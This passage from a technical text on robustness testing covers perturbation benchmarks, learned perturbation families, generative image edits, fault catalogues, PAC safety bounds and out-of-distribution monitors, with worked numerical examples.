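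Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 classifiers on generated pictures of weather and artistic styles. Their ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength, which supports the earlier warning against relying on one average. The results also qualify the finding about training data, because networks that first learned from unlabelled images were more robust than networks that learned from a larger labelled set.

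The on-road retraining result is much more encouraging, because the network retrained on synthetic perturbations performed far better with real raindrops, mud and glare. The benefit carried over here and not to ImageNetV2, perhaps because the training used many types of perturbation, some of which probably had effects similar to the real ones. A black rectangle, for instance, hides part of the road much as mud does. The car also drove on the street where it had been trained, so the disturbance was the main change.

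These studies therefore give some reason to expect f to be well below 100% for weather that hides or distorts part of a familiar view. None of them measures f for a whole system, and they give no reason for optimism about disturbances unlike anything in the training data.

### Learning a perturbation family from pairs of pictures

If nobody can write down a formula for a disturbance, a network may be able to learn the disturbance from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains two networks together on pairs of pictures, each made up of a clean picture and a disturbed version of it. An encoder takes both pictures and summarises their difference in a list of numbers, z. A decoder, g, takes z and the clean picture, x, and is trained to reconstruct the disturbed picture.

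After training, the tester no longer needs the encoder. Any z within a distance ε of the centre gives a disturbed version of any new picture, so the learned perturbation family is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The list z replaces θ, and the tester can sample or search it like any other parameter. Its numbers usually have no physical unit, so a failure at a certain z can't be compared with a weather record.

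Wong and Kolter require a learned family to contain a close approximation of every real disturbed picture, so that a search for the worst case doesn't miss any. They also require it to give real disturbances a high probability, so that random draws look realistic. They prove that their training method meets both requirements if the two networks fit the data well enough.

They first trained the method on 12 corruption types applied to small photographs, then used the learned family to train classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

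| Training of the classifier | Clean pictures | The 12 corruptions | Three other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| With the corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| With random draws from the learned family | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 |
| With the worst draws from the learned family | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 |

The learned family worked better than the pictures it was trained on, perhaps because it also produces mixtures of corruptions. But the three corruptions left out of training (one type of weather, one type of blur and one digital effect) came from the same categories as the 12 training types. The last column therefore shows transfer to similar corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues would expect.

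A second experiment used real changes in lighting, from about 1,000 scenes each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at every point of a picture. Training directly on the photographs gave the best score on these real changes, 45.2%, against 41.7% for training on the worst draws from the learned family. In the hardest search for bad lighting, the network trained on the photographs scored 27.1% and the one trained on the worst draws scored 35.4%. That search drew its lighting from the learned family, which favours the network trained on it.

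The method assumes that someone can photograph the same scene with and without the disturbance. This is easy for lamps in a room but much harder for a snowstorm, because parked cars will have moved by the time the snow settles. No pairs exist for a disturbance that nobody has encountered or recognised, so the family of perturbations can include its effects only by chance.

The choice of ε can also exclude disturbances that are in the data. The largest ε that Wong and Kolter used for the corruptions was the 75th percentile of the distances in their encoded examples, so about a quarter of the examples were beyond it. A larger ε would include more of them, but might also produce images that could not come from a camera.

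### Editing images with a generative model

Generative image models don't need matching pairs. Dünkel and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. For each combination of an object and a shift, such as a dog and snow, they train a small adjustment ΔW to the model's weights W. The adjustment moves the result from "dog" towards "dog in snow", and the tester controls its strength s:

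W_s = W + s · ΔW.

At s = 0 the picture has no added snow, and higher values add more. The adjustment stays off during the early steps, which determine the layout, so the dog keeps its shape and position. The tester can therefore use s as a severity scale for effects that are hard to program, such as snow lying on an animal's back, and can record the lowest s at which the classifier fails on each picture.

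At high strengths, the snow may bury the dog or turn it into something else, and a classifier that no longer reports a dog is then right. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the pictures with four automatic checks and discard any picture that fails at least two. Two of the checks compare the picture with its written description, and the other two compare it with the version without snow. On pictures that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of those that had lost their object, but also 12% of those that were still valid. An older type of filter removed 90% of the first group and 36% of the second.

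The filter's remaining mistakes matter most when the alterations are strong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 mildly altered pictures have lost their object. If the filter's error rates are the same at every strength, it leaves 6 invalid pictures and 836 valid ones, so a perfect classifier would appear to fail on 0.7% of them. If half of 1,000 strongly altered pictures have lost their object, the filter leaves 60 invalid pictures and 440 valid ones, and a perfect classifier would appear to fail on 12%. The measured failure rate can also be too low if the valid pictures that the filter removes are mainly difficult ones. A tester who wants to measure a failure rate below 1% would need people to check the pictures.

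Generated pictures also differ from photographs even without a disturbance. An ordinary classifier recognised 68% of the objects in standard Stable Diffusion pictures, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to how each class looks in ImageNet. A classifier may therefore fail because of how Stable Diffusion draws an object rather than because of the disturbance, so the tester should count only failures on pictures whose undisturbed version the classifier recognised.

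Someone still has to name the shift, so this method can't produce a disturbance nobody has thought of. It also depends on what the model learned from its training images. People seldom photograph and caption the view through a dirty sensor cover, so a model may draw it poorly even when the tester describes it exactly.

### Catalogues of text and tool faults

Testers of language models and robot instructions often write a fixed list of faults. *ToolRobustBench*, for example, uses renamed tools, timeouts and altered outputs. The faults don't have to be placed on a scale, and each test has a clear pass or fail result.

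The overall score depends on which entries are in the list. Suppose an agent fails on 4 of 20 faults, a rate of 20%. Adding 20 harmless rewordings that the agent handles correctly lowers the rate to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed. Reporting results separately for each kind of fault avoids this problem. Converting those results into a failure rate in use would also require knowing how often each kind of fault occurs, which a list of examples doesn't provide.

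Testers who use a catalogue assume that each entry represents other faults of its kind. Evidence from language models gives some reason to doubt this. Taori and colleagues report that, in earlier studies of single-word replacements, robustness to artificial replacements carried over only to a limited extent to natural ones.

Developers can check for this by withholding whole kinds of fault. Mintun and colleagues recommend such a split for image corruptions, because ImageNet-C has only 15 types and a training method can easily suit those 15 by chance. For an agent, developers could make repairs using renamed tools and timeouts, then test the result on altered outputs, which they had withheld. If the agent improves only on the faults used for the repairs, it probably hasn't become more robust in general. The test can still be too easy, since the same people usually invent both the faults used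 for repairs and the ones withheld.

An attacker who plants misleading documents can read the published catalogue and write one that isn't in it. The probability u then depends on the attacker's choices, so past frequencies are a poor guide to it.

### Bounds from recorded disturbances

Engineers may have measurements of a disturbance, such as thousands of recorded gusts, without knowing its distribution. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) computes a safety bound from the recordings. The method assumes that engineers know the exact function f that gives the system's next state, f(x, d), from the current state x and the disturbance d.

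The method looks for a function h that marks out a safe region:

1. Choose a form for h, for example a polynomial, with m coefficients to be determined.
2. Require h to be zero or negative in every unsafe state that the system could reach in one step.
3. Require that h(f(x, d)) ≥ 0.99 × h(x) for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance d.
4. Let an optimiser find coefficients that satisfy these conditions and make h as large as possible on average over the safe states.

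The states where h is positive form the safe region. If the system starts there, none of the recorded disturbances can push it out in one step. To extend the result to new disturbances, the number of recordings M has to satisfy

M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

Then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance keeps the system in the region with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the system stays there for k steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^k. The formula includes m because a function with more coefficients can fit the recordings more closely without holding for new disturbances.

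A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, the method needs 200 × (6.9 + 15), or about 4,400, recordings. The system then stays in the region for five steps with a probability of at least 95%. Over 600 steps (30 seconds at 20 steps per second), the guaranteed probability falls to 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. Raising that probability to 99% would take about 2.6 million recordings.

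The bound also requires the disturbances at successive steps to be independent draws from one distribution. Real disturbances often persist from one step to the next. A crosswind can push a vehicle the same way for a minute, and TaxiNet's errors depended on where the aircraft was. The distribution can also change. Recordings from June contain no icing, so a bound computed from them does not account for icing in winter, and it does not indicate that conditions have changed.

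Even when the assumptions hold, the method may find no safe region, as happened at the settings tested in three of the ten examples, including a model of a jet engine. For these cases, Wu and colleagues offer a version that places a condition on the average effect of the recorded disturbances instead of on the effect of each one. This version gave usable results for the jet engine, but it covers only one step at a time. All the examples are small systems with two to six state variables and polynomial equations, a form that doesn't fit a camera and a neural network.

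Engineers who don't know f can guarantee even less. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use only recorded pairs of a state and the next state. They argue that such data generally can't support guarantees over many steps unless engineers also know something more, such as how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. Their guarantee covers one step from most of the safe states, for example 99% of them by volume. An aircraft could still spend most of its time in the remaining 1%, for instance because its controller steers it there.

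Samari and colleagues call generalising from observed to unobserved behaviour a central challenge for every method that computes guarantees directly from data. The methods above generalise by assuming that future disturbances come from the same source as the recorded ones. If a new source appears, it adds to u.

### Estimating how often untested conditions occur

The formula for the overall bound is useful only with a value for u. The most direct way to get one is to fix Θ, collect new records from the field, and count how many contain a condition outside it. Suppose 12 of 5,000 randomly chosen drives do. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for u is then 0.12% to 0.42%. If about 3,700 clean simulated runs have also shown p to be below 0.1% with 97.5% confidence, the tester can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is no more than

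(1 − 0.0042) × 0.1% + 0.42% = 0.52%.

Disturbances that no parameter describes are hard to count. A drive in moderate fog may look like part of Θ, even if the fog also left a film of water on the lens that no parameter describes. Reviewers can mark only what they recognise, and a camera log doesn't show a disturbance that affected only the radar. The sample also represents only the places and seasons in which the fleet has driven.

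Wiesbrock requires test cases to be complete and representative of the operating conditions. He judges completeness against a structured list of those conditions, so a test can cover every class on the list and still miss a condition that the list omits. Checking field records against the list would reveal some of these omissions.

A different estimate uses the rate at which new kinds of event appear. Suppose testers note the most unusual event in each of 10,000 drives, and 30 kinds of event occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next drive brings a kind never seen before is

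30 / 10,000 = 0.3%.

This is because, if we remove each drive from the log in turn, exactly 30 of the 10,000 drives have an event of a kind that appears in none of the others. So even if the testers could add every recorded kind of event to Θ, u would still be about 0.3%. A longer log lowers the estimate only if the number of one-off events grows more slowly than the number of drives.

The estimate depends on how finely people divide events into kinds. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa on the road are three one-off events, but if the testers file all three under "debris", they may find no one-off events and estimate u as zero. Each category should be narrow enough that the system is likely to respond the same way to everything in it. The estimate also assumes that the mix of events stays the same, so it doesn't account for new types of vehicle or road sign.

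Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs can process far more data than people can. Such a monitor typically compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Let s be the share of truly unfamiliar inputs that it flags and a the share of familiar ones that it flags by mistake. The overall share of flagged inputs is F = us + (1 − u)a, so

u = (F − a) / (s − a).

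If the monitor flags 2.5% of inputs, with s = 80% and a = 2%, then u is about 0.64%. But most of the alarms are false, so a small error in a causes a large error in u. If a is actually 2.4%, u is 0.13%, and if a is 1.6%, u is 1.15%.

An error in s can matter even more, and testers can measure s only on unfamiliar inputs they already have. If the monitor flags 80% of those inputs but only 20% of the kinds nobody has thought of, the same 2.5% of flagged inputs could mean u is 2.8%.

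A monitor can also reduce the danger directly, by stopping the vehicle whenever it raises an alarm. If stopping is always safe, an unfamiliar input can cause a failure only when it raises no alarm, and the overall bound becomes (1 − u)p + u(1 − s). For p = 0.1%, u = 1% and s = 80%, the bound falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. If s is really 20%, the bound is 0.9%, and the vehicle still stops for false alarms. A monitor can also miss an input that looks familiar. It might not have raised an alarm for the side marking that TaxiNet mistook for the centreline, because the marking was ordinary paint on an ordinary runway.
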